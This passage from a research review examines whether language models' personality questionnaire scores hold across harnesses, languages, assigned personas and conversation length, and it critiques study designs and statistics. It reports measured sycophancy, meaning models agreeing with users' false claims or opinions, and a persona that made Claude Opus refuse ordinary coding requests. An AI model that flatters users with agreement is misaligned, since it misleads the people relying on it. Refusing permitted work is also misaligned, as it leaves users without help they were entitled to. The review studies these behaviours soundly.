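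Nine models are too few to support Jeong's conclusion that the two are fully independent. The 95% interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.67, so a strong link in either direction remains possible. The examples do show that a model can be very obedient in one sense and not at all in the other. A single compliance score would hide that difference, which is another reason to ask about specific habits.

The system still relies partly on self-report, since two of its measures are the model's ratings of its own responses. There is also little evidence that the profiles predict behaviour elsewhere. Jeong describes how four of the models played games such as poker and judges that their play fits their profiles, but made no predictions beforehand.

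*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that agents have stable traits. Banerjee and Raichura analysed 9,191 attempts by six older systems to fix software problems. They described each attempt by 12 features, such as its length and how often the agent ran tests, and trained a program to predict success from them. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each attempt. Their consistency score is the average similarity of these 12 contributions between pairs of attempts, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance.

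| System | All runs | Repeated attempts at one task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The sixth system, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 over all its runs but had too few repeated attempts for a reliable second figure. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that the Llama agents behave fairly similarly when they repeat a task but have no consistent approach across tasks.

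The gap between the Llama agents and the others depends heavily on the method. When the researchers compared the 12 features directly, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude and GPT models were no longer ahead as a group. The contributions can exaggerate small differences. For example, if the program favours runs of under 30 steps, runs of 28 and 32 steps can receive opposite contributions, while runs of 40 and 100 steps receive similar ones.

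All the Llama agents also used the same harness, which may explain part of the gap. The two columns don't cover the same runs, because the second includes only tasks with at least three attempts. This may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at the same task look less alike than its attempts at different tasks.

The Llama result, if right, doesn't contradict the consistency found in the public records, because the two studies measured different things. Banerjee and Raichura's score can fall when a system works differently on different tasks, even if every other system changes in the same way. The public-records study tested the rank order of systems, which a shared change doesn't affect. Someone who wants to know how often an agent will run tests on a particular kind of task would still need figures for that kind of task.

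## The same model in another harness or with an assigned personality

The studies of agents' recorded work either used one harness or used several and adjusted for the differences statistically. An experiment can instead keep the model fixed and change the harness or the personality assigned in the prompt. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* lists four ways an agent differs from the bare model: it receives longer and messier inputs, has more possible actions, gets feedback from its environment, and works with plans and stored memories. Any of these differences could stop a questionnaire score from predicting the agent's behavior, and most experiments change several at once.

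### GPT-4o-mini inside two agent frameworks

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the NEO-FFI to GPT-4o-mini directly and inside two agent frameworks, CAMEL and AutoGen, with their default settings. The test has 12 statements per trait, each answered from 1 to 5, so a trait total runs from 12 to 60. The systems took the test first in neutral conditions and again after a prompt that described a place, such as a bar or a workplace, and a life event, such as a divorce or job loss.

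| System | Trait totals before | Change in conscientiousness across places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | Conscientiousness 44.7, agreeableness 44.0 | about −2 |
| In CAMEL | Openness 40.6, agreeableness 43.4 | −4 to −6 |
| In AutoGen | Openness and conscientiousness about 46–50 | nearly −20 in several places |

Before any scenario, GPT-4o-mini scored one to five points higher on conscientiousness in AutoGen than on its own, a difference of at most 0.4 points per statement. The later fall of twenty points was far larger. It averages 1.7 points for each of the 12 statements, enough to move a typical answer most of the way from "agree" to "disagree".

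The place alone can't explain that fall, because the second prompt differed from the first in other ways. It told the model to immerse itself fully in the situation, which might influence its reactions. It also listed the model's earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell sharply in nearly every place, which suggests a cause common to the retests. Repeating the retest without a place or event would show how much the instruction and earlier results matter. The frameworks' default settings may also add text, so sending that exact text to the model without the framework would separate the effect of the wording from that of the software.

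The published results also conflict. In *Exploring Personality Trait Change of LLM-Based AI Systems*, an earlier version of the project, Ma and Wang found that AutoGen's scores hardly changed with context. The later paper's main text lists GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 among the models, but its appendix lists GPT-4o and Claude 2.0.

The table of life events has a more serious problem. All 30 effects for Claude equal the effects from human studies multiplied by a fixed number for each trait, such as 1.3 for openness and 1.4 for conscientiousness. Separate measurements are unlikely to match so exactly. The detailed tables have no rows for AutoGen, so its 20-point fall is supported only by a chart and the accompanying description.

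The experiment shows at most that a harness can change how a model describes itself. The "agents" only answered a questionnaire, so the results are no evidence of how they would behave with tools.

### Harnesses and sycophancy

A larger experiment tested sycophancy instead of the Big Five. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered the main hypotheses in advance and put the same questions to six models, both directly and through three harnesses. On the sycophancy questions, a user expressed an opinion and the model chose between answers, one of which agreed with the user.

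The map-reduce harness had the model split each question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 16.8 percentage points less often in this harness than when asked directly, while Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often. The gap between the models therefore shifted by 35.6 points, enough to turn a 30-point lead for Opus into a deficit, even though the average change across the two models was only 1 point.

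The cause may be the question format, because map-reduce usually removed the answer options before the model worked on the parts. In a separate test with five models, replacing multiple choice with open answers raised resistance to the user's opinion by 19.6 points. The top scorer also changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6. But the two formats used different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't reflect behaviour alone.

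Gringras also notes that the experiment can't separate the effects of a harness's structure from those of the prompts inside it. The models were also still answering questions rather than doing jobs. One harness offered a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, but the models used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that the harness strongly affected how coding models used tools. In a generic harness, the models relied heavily on shell commands and short Python scripts to edit files.

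### Personality files on a social network

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed the personality of agents in a working harness, OpenClaw, which reads an agent's personality from one file and its operating rules from another. They ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents.

Agents that all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote posts and comments averaging between 9 and 261 words, depending on which of four personality files they had. With four different sets of rules about autonomy and memory, the averages ranged from 66 to 93 words, compared with 92 for an agent with the default files. The personality files had the larger effect on length, but they also gave more direct instructions about style. Oracle, the agent that averaged nine words, was told to speak rarely.

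The broad trait labels were less informative than those instructions. The researchers classed both Oracle and another agent, Contrarian, as low in agreeableness, but Contrarian used 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences and Oracle used three.

Each condition had only one agent, so nobody knows how much two agents with identical files would have differed. The regular prompt also varied between conditions. It told the default agent to engage according to its personality file, which encouraged it to have opinions, but told the four agents with new rules to engage according to those rules. This could explain why all four disagreed less often than the default agent.

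### Disagreeable agents in teams

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested whether an assigned personality affects results as well as style. Teams of three agents wrote code, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over a price. All the agents in a team had the same model and assigned personality.

The disagreeable prompt described each agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. With this prompt, disagreements between GPT-4o agents in the coding teams rose from almost none to 45% of the classified acts, while acknowledgements of a teammate's contribution fell from 56% to 7%. Claude agents became openly insulting, but GPT-4o agents stayed professional.

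Such adjectives describe a trait but are also hostile in tone, so the researchers tried a neutral paraphrase, which described the agent as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. With the paraphrase, the effect should disappear if the hostile wording caused it, but some of it should remain if the trait did.

The table gives the average number of milestones that an LLM judge credited to each team, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

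| Task and model | No assigned personality | Hostile adjectives | Neutral paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding, Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Coding, DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Coding, Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Research, GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Research, Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Research, DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
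| Research, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Bargaining, GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| Bargaining, DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |
| Bargaining, Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that low agreeableness barely affects coding results but harms research and bargaining. They suggest the difference arises because code has to satisfy formal rules however rudely the agents talk, while a research idea depends on the discussion itself.

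Only GPT-4o clearly fits this contrast between coding and research. Claude's milestones held up under the hostile prompt in both tasks, and Grok's fell significantly in both. DeepSeek's fall in coding wasn't statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the coding baseline is 10.7 in one table and 12.1 in another, which makes the fall either 18% or 27%.

The coding comparisons are also imprecise. For GPT-4o, the estimated fall was 0.51 standard deviations, with an interval from a rise of 0.35 to a fall of 1.46. Even Claude's rise from 12.1 to 17.5 coding milestones with an agreeable prompt wasn't significant. The separate ratings of code quality can't rule out harm either, because GPT-4o's code already had the lowest possible rating, 1 out of 5, with no assigned personality.

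In research, the paraphrase removed about three-quarters of GPT-4o's fall but only about a tenth of Grok's and DeepSeek's. In coding, it almost eliminated open disagreement in the three models with published figures. Hostile wording therefore explains most of the change in tone, but not all of the change in results.

However, the control doesn't fully isolate the trait. The paraphrase drops "very" and replaces selfishness and distrust with candour and independence, so it may describe a milder trait as well as using kinder words. A blind judge could check whether both prompts produce the same level of agreeableness. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) follows the warning about loaded words by including a strength and a drawback in each description. For example, it describes the conscientious agent as one that reliably finishes what it starts but can be slow to abandon a plan.

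In bargaining, an agent told to be "very uncooperative" might just refuse every deal. To test this, the researchers compared these disagreeable agents with agents told to keep making offers but never accept one. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 63% for the agents told never to accept. For Claude, the figures were 36% and 0%. The disagreeable agents were still negotiating, so the prompt did more than make them refuse.

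### How far a persona can move a model

A model's training may limit what an assigned personality can change. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite. They wrote a short prompt for a high level of each Big Five trait and one for a sceptic who questions assumptions. The models then did five kinds of task, including a sycophancy test in which a user confidently made 20 false claims. The table shows how often each model agreed with the claims.

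| Assigned personality | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Openness | 15% | 45% |
| Conscientiousness | 15% | 40% |
| Extraversion | 15% | 50% |
| Agreeableness | 15% | 35% |
| Neuroticism | 20% | 45% |
| Sceptic | 15% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Claude has an "alignment floor", a level of resistance that personas don't change, and that Nova has none. They propose measuring the floor by the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates, and counting a gap of less than 10 points as safe.

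Twenty claims are too few for that rule. If Nova's true rate were 30% in all seven conditions and each condition used fresh claims, chance alone would produce a gap of about 28 points on average. Using the same claims throughout should reduce that gap. It probably also explains why Claude's results are so uniform, since Claude may have failed on the same three claims almost every time. That would show that Claude is stable on those claims, but not that it is stable on others.

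The differences for Nova are uncertain too. The published p-values are 0.17 for extraversion and 0.046 for the sceptic, but these match one-sided tests. The usual two-sided test gives 0.33 and 0.09. The researchers also argue that all five traits would raise the rate by chance only 3.1% of the time, but this treats the five comparisons as independent when they all use the same control. If the personas had no effect, the control would have the lowest of the six rates about one time in six.

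The researchers also gave the models the ten-item BFI, and the scores corresponded poorly to sycophancy. The extraversion prompt raised Claude's extraversion score from 3.0 to 5.0 without changing its sycophancy. Nova already scored the maximum of 5.0 for conscientiousness, so the conscientiousness prompt couldn't raise its score, but its sycophancy rate was 10 points higher with the prompt. The neuroticism prompt lowered Nova's neuroticism score from 2.0 to 1.0, perhaps because the prompt described caution more than distress. Claude refused to take the questionnaire with that prompt.

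Comparing Claude and Nova can't show that stronger alignment training caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. Resistance also depends on what the persona implies. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a librarian persona stopped Claude Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases but had practically no effect on GPT-5.5. A persona can also change a model's voice without changing its judgement. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes two characters on the same model that sounded completely different but gave much the same advice about a friend's weak novel.

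### Assigned traits and default scores

The effect of a prompt doesn't show that a model's default score predicts its behaviour, and the same is true of the assigned profiles in Serapio-García and colleagues' writing test. Three imaginary models illustrate how much the effect of a prompt and the predictive value of a default score can differ.

| Model | Default agreeableness score | Deals by default | Deals with an agreeable prompt |
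|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 20% | 50% |
| B | 4.0 | 30% | 60% |
| C | 3.6 | 40% | 70% |

The prompt raises every model's rate by 30 points, so assigned agreeableness affects behavior in this task. But the higher a model's default score, the lower its rate.

In the persona-limit study, Claude and Nova both scored 4.0 on agreeableness by default and 5.0 with the agreeable prompt. Yet without a persona, Nova agreed with six of 20 false claims and Claude with three. The equal scores did not reflect this difference, though with so few claims it could be chance.

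Assigning a personality can also make a questionnaire look better than it is. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, personas made models' self-reports more consistent between separate sessions but didn't make their behaviour match those reports. The researchers also tested 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait without personas, giving the questionnaire and task in the same session. Only three correlations were significant, and one of those was in the expected direction. But these correlations compare runs of the same model, so they don't show whether default scores can rank different models.

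A default score may still be useful when a persona prompt fails to change a model's behaviour. If training has fixed that behaviour so firmly that no persona changes it, the default score may predict it especially well.

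## What each design can and cannot show

A study's design limits what it can show, however much data it produces. The table compares ten of the studies, and its last column gives the main alternative explanation for each study's central result.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Stability tested | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Model, item keying | English items in fresh chats | None (tested whether scores reflect a trait) | Models share traits, so mostly bias is left to vary |
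| Huang and colleagues' BFI study | Language, wording, option labels, scale order | GPT-3.5 | Mean-level, ipsative | Averages hide large shifts in a few prompts |
| Nagao and colleagues | Language, role, style, assigned trait | Speaking model and judge | Mean-level | The judge reads the two languages differently |
| Tosato and colleagues | Item order, wording, earlier items | Model, questionnaire | Mean-level, for single items | The effect is specific to questionnaires |
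| *Stick to your role!* | Topic and length of earlier conversation | Model, values questionnaire | Rank-order (of characters), ipsative | Characters converge on the default assistant |
| Lu and colleagues | Subject of conversation | Model, no system message | Mean-level (position on the assistant axis) | Simulated users differ from real ones |
| Han and colleagues' set tasks | System message, temperature, repeat | One model per regression | None (tested whether self-reports predict choices) | Scores vary too little within a model |
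| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | Model, task, harness | Nothing, so the researchers adjusted statistically | Rank-order across tasks | Harnesses affect some models more than others |
| Yu and colleagues | Harness, imagined place or event | GPT-4o-mini, questionnaire | Mean-level | Added text changes the answers |
| Gringras | Harness, benchmark | Six models, largely the same questions | Mean-level, for each model | One harness removes the answer options |

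Most of these designs show whether a model's scores change between settings. Someone choosing between models also needs to know whether the models rank in the same order across settings, and only the study of public records tested that for traits.

### Splitting the variation in a score

Generalisability theory is a statistical method for working out how far a score from one set of conditions holds under others. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it to language models that rate text. It works equally well for models that take a test:

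score = overall average + model effect + setting effect + model-by-setting effect + residual

The model effect is how much a model's average score across all settings differs from other models' averages. A setting effect shifts every model's score equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. A model-by-setting effect is a shift that differs between models. For example, if testing in Korean lowers model A's score by 0.6 but doesn't change model B's, A can fall from first place to second, and the ranking found in English would then not hold in Korean. The residual covers differences between runs of the same model in the same setting.

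To estimate all four parts, a researcher needs to test several models more than once in each of several settings. A researcher who tests only one model can't separate a setting effect from a model-by-setting effect, and one who runs each combination only once can't separate the model-by-setting effect from the residual.

The generalisability coefficient then shows how well scores separate the models. For *L* languages and *R* runs in each, it is

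*G* = model variance / (model variance + model-by-language variance / *L* + residual variance / (*L* × *R*))

Suppose the variances are 0.20 for model, 0.10 for model by language and 0.20 for the residual. If each model's score is averaged over ten runs in one language, the model's share of the variance in scores is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02), or about 0.63.

| Languages | Runs per language | Runs per model | Coefficient |
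|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.89 |

Adding forty runs in English barely helps, because it reduces only the residual. Spreading the original ten runs over five languages helps much more.

The 0.63 is also the expected correlation between the models' scores in two randomly chosen languages. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 29% of pairs of models would rank in the opposite order in the second language. But a repeat of the English test would correlate with the original at 0.94, because the model-by-language effect would be the same both times. A high retest correlation in English is therefore weak evidence that the models would rank in the same order in Korean.

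The coefficient leaves out the setting effect, which matters to anyone who needs the score itself, such as a developer who requires extraversion above 3.0. If languages also differed with a variance of 0.10, the coefficient for absolute scores would be 0.48 with one language and 0.82 with five.

Whether a model-by-setting effect counts as error depends on the purpose of the test. A company that will use a model only in Korean should test it in Korean, and how that model differs in Korean is part of what the company wants to know. Kriegmair and Wulff applied the same kind of analysis to word ratings and treated the model-by-word effect as the models' individuality.

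A setting can also have a small overall effect but affect individual models very differently. In Gringras's experiment, the choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But one harness moved the sycophancy scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions. The coefficient for a combined score over the four benchmarks was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the data can't show whether such a score separates the six models well or not at all.

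The theory applies to LLM judges too. Kishore simulated 7,200 ratings of short written requests by three imaginary judge models, with four wordings of the instructions. Repeated ratings by the same judge with the same wording agreed at about 0.93. The coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74 once differences between judges and wordings counted as error. Five repeats by one judge raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

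Adding judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into every simulated judge, and neither the coefficients nor the usual measures of agreement with human raters revealed it. It appeared only in a direct check of whether the gap between the judges and the human raters grew with answer length.

### How response bias weakens a link with behaviour

Response bias adds variation to a questionnaire score that has nothing to do with the trait, which weakens the score's correlation with behaviour. If *T* and *B* are the trait's and the bias's shares of the systematic variation between models, and *p* is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, then

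observed correlation = true correlation × √(*T* / (*T* + (1 − 2*p*)² *B*))

Suppose the trait accounts for 15% and bias for 85%, a split within the range Meyer and colleagues found, and the trait's true correlation with some behaviour is 0.5.

| Items | Weight on the bias | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All forward | 1 | 0.19 |
| 8 forward, 2 reverse | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 28 forward, 16 reverse | 0.27 | 0.42 |
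| Half forward, half reverse | 0 | 0.50 |

The third row has the same mix of items as the whole BFI. The BFI's five scales differ in their keying, so the loss also differs by trait.

The calculation assumes that bias shifts every item equally, that no answers hit the ends of the scale, and that bias is unrelated to both the trait and the behaviour. It also leaves out random noise, which would lower all four correlations further.

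If bias affects the behaviour, it can create a correlation instead of weakening one. A model that tends to say "yes" may agree with questionnaire items and also with a user's opinion in a yes/no sycophancy task. If the bias correlated with the behaviour at 0.3 and the trait were unrelated to it, an all-forward scale would still correlate with the behaviour at 0.28, while a balanced scale would correlate at zero.

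Bias can't explain every weak result. If the true correlation were 0.30, bias would lower it only to about 0.25, given the BFI's mix of items. The correlations between models' BFI scores and their habits as agents are near zero, so something else must account for most of the drop from 0.30.

### What randomising a setting identifies

A researcher can keep the model fixed and randomly assign a language, a conversation history or a harness to each run. With enough runs, any difference in the average score is an effect of the assigned setting. This is easier with models than with people, because a model in a fresh chat has no memory of earlier tests and can take the same test in every setting. Running the settings in random order also protects against changes over time, such as an unannounced update.

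The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed, on one measure and for one model. For example, the agents that Yu and colleagues tested had both the framework's software and a system prompt about the personality test. A researcher has to add these separately to find out which one matters.

Length and content are also hard to separate in a conversation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) used nine neutral exchanges to try to separate them. The simulated patients' scores on an eating disorder questionnaire rose over the conversation in four of five models, although scores from separate conversations had been very consistent. Because the exchanges were neutral, their subject probably didn't cause the rise. But the cause could be the amount of text, the number of turns or the patient description's weakening influence on the model.

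Randomisation also can't show that a measure means the same thing in both settings. In a study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, models played people with high levels of ADHD. Between turns 6 and 18, the average self-report rose by 0.20 points, while observers' ratings of the same conversations fell by 3.50. A researcher would report stability from the questionnaire alone but drift from the observers' ratings alone. Randomly assigning conversation length wouldn't settle which measure was right.

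The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. In the shop experiment by Nagao and colleagues, salespeople seemed fairly similar whichever trait the prompt assigned, except for neuroticism. A researcher who studied only sales conversations would conclude that most assigned traits hardly matter. Randomly assigning settings within such a study supports sound conclusions about its tasks and simulated users, but not about customers in general. Drawing tasks and opening messages from real use would help, as would treating the task as another setting in the analysis of variance.

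### Few models, related models and new versions

Estimates of how much models differ are imprecise when a study includes only a few models. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance between three judge models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. More ratings from the same three models would hardly narrow that interval.

Related models add less information than their number suggests. Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents because each is a separately trained system. But models in a family may share training data and methods, and so give similar answers. Suppose a study has 60 models in 12 families of five, and that family membership accounts for 80% of the variation in both the personality score and the behaviour. For a correlation between the two, the effective number of models is about

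60 / (1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 17

An observed correlation of zero would then have a 95% interval of about ±0.48, compared with ±0.25 for 60 unrelated models. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole families when they calculate intervals. They can also check whether a result holds when they leave out each family in turn.

Model updates cause a different problem. If a researcher tests a model in English in March and in Korean in June, the effect of an update in between will look like an effect of language. Alternating the languages on the same days avoids this. Meyer and colleagues gave the proprietary models the personality test on 15 April 2026 and the risk tasks on 27 May, and Google has since retired one of the Gemini identifiers they used. Kishore recommends recording version numbers and dates, keeping the raw answers, and using open-weight models where possible, because developers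 can't change a copy that a researcher has already downloaded.

### Finding no link and showing there is none

A correlation that isn't statistically significant may be zero, or the study may be too small to detect it. For example, the correlation between extraversion and energetic writing in agents was near zero, but the result was still barely compatible with a correlation as strong as the one usually found in people.

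Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. They decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Gringras set the limit at 2 percentage points. Two of the three harnesses lowered average safety scores by 0.8 points each. Both effects were statistically significant but within the limit. This applies only to the average over models and benchmarks, since individual models could still change by much more.

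Equivalence tests of correlations need many models. If the true correlation is zero, researchers need about 93 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of ruling out correlations of 0.3 or more in either direction at the usual 5% level. To rule out correlations of 0.1 or more, they need about 850, over three times as many as the 244 in Zierahn and colleagues' panel. It is therefore very hard to show that questionnaire scores have no relation at all to behaviour, but researchers can realistically show that any relation is too weak to guide the choice of a model.

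### Crossing language, length and tools

Testing each setting separately can miss effects that appear only in combination. These invented extraversion scores for one model show how.

| | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Korean | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Korean alone lowers the model's score by 0.2, and a long conversation alone lowers it by 0.1. If the two effects simply added, the model would score 3.3 in a long Korean conversation, but it scores 2.7. Only a crossed experiment, which tests every combination of language and conversation length, would reveal the extra drop of 0.6.

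A crossed experiment on transfer could use 20 models, four languages and three conversation lengths. It would also need three levels of tool use: no harness, the harness's text with its tools switched off, and the full harness. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the wording. This design has 36 settings, or 720 combinations of model and setting. Running five conversations for each combination, and asking each item of a balanced 60-item questionnaire in a separate copy of each conversation, would produce 216,000 answers. That is about a tenth of what Tosato and colleagues collected, although answers in long conversations take more computation.

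The researchers would also need measures that don't depend on self-report. Bilingual raters could judge a sample of the conversations, and the agents could do tasks that allow several ways of working. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) offers an example of such tasks in coding. It identifies models by how they inspect, edit and test code, since two agents can reach the same correct solution in different ways. Each task has two versions that require the same function, and agents do each version in a fresh session.

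The hardest choice is whether to give every model the same transcript or let each model write its own replies. A shared transcript keeps the history identical but includes replies that the model didn't write, which can affect its behavior. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), when Qwen3.5-27B took over sessions begun by the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it checked its work less and mentioned budgets less often, nearly matching the smaller model. Conversations in which each model writes its own replies are more realistic but soon differ in content. Running both versions would show how much of a change comes from the model and how much from the transcript it was given.

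The design should also include a score taken before any conversation. In *Stick to your role!*, the characters' ranking without a conversation was closer to their ranking after a conversation than the rankings after different conversations were to each other. Different topics changed the ranking in different ways, and the original ranking fell in between. A single-turn score could therefore be a better starting point than a score from one arbitrary conversation, even if it isn't precise for any particular conversation.

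None of the ten studies in the table varied language, conversation length and tool use together on the same models. Gringras came closest, scoring 60,112 answers across combinations of model, harness and benchmark. But the benchmarks measured safety rather than personality, and the experiment didn't vary language or conversation length. Nagao and colleagues varied language but used only one model to produce the dialogues, so their results can't show whether different models would keep the same ranking in Japanese.
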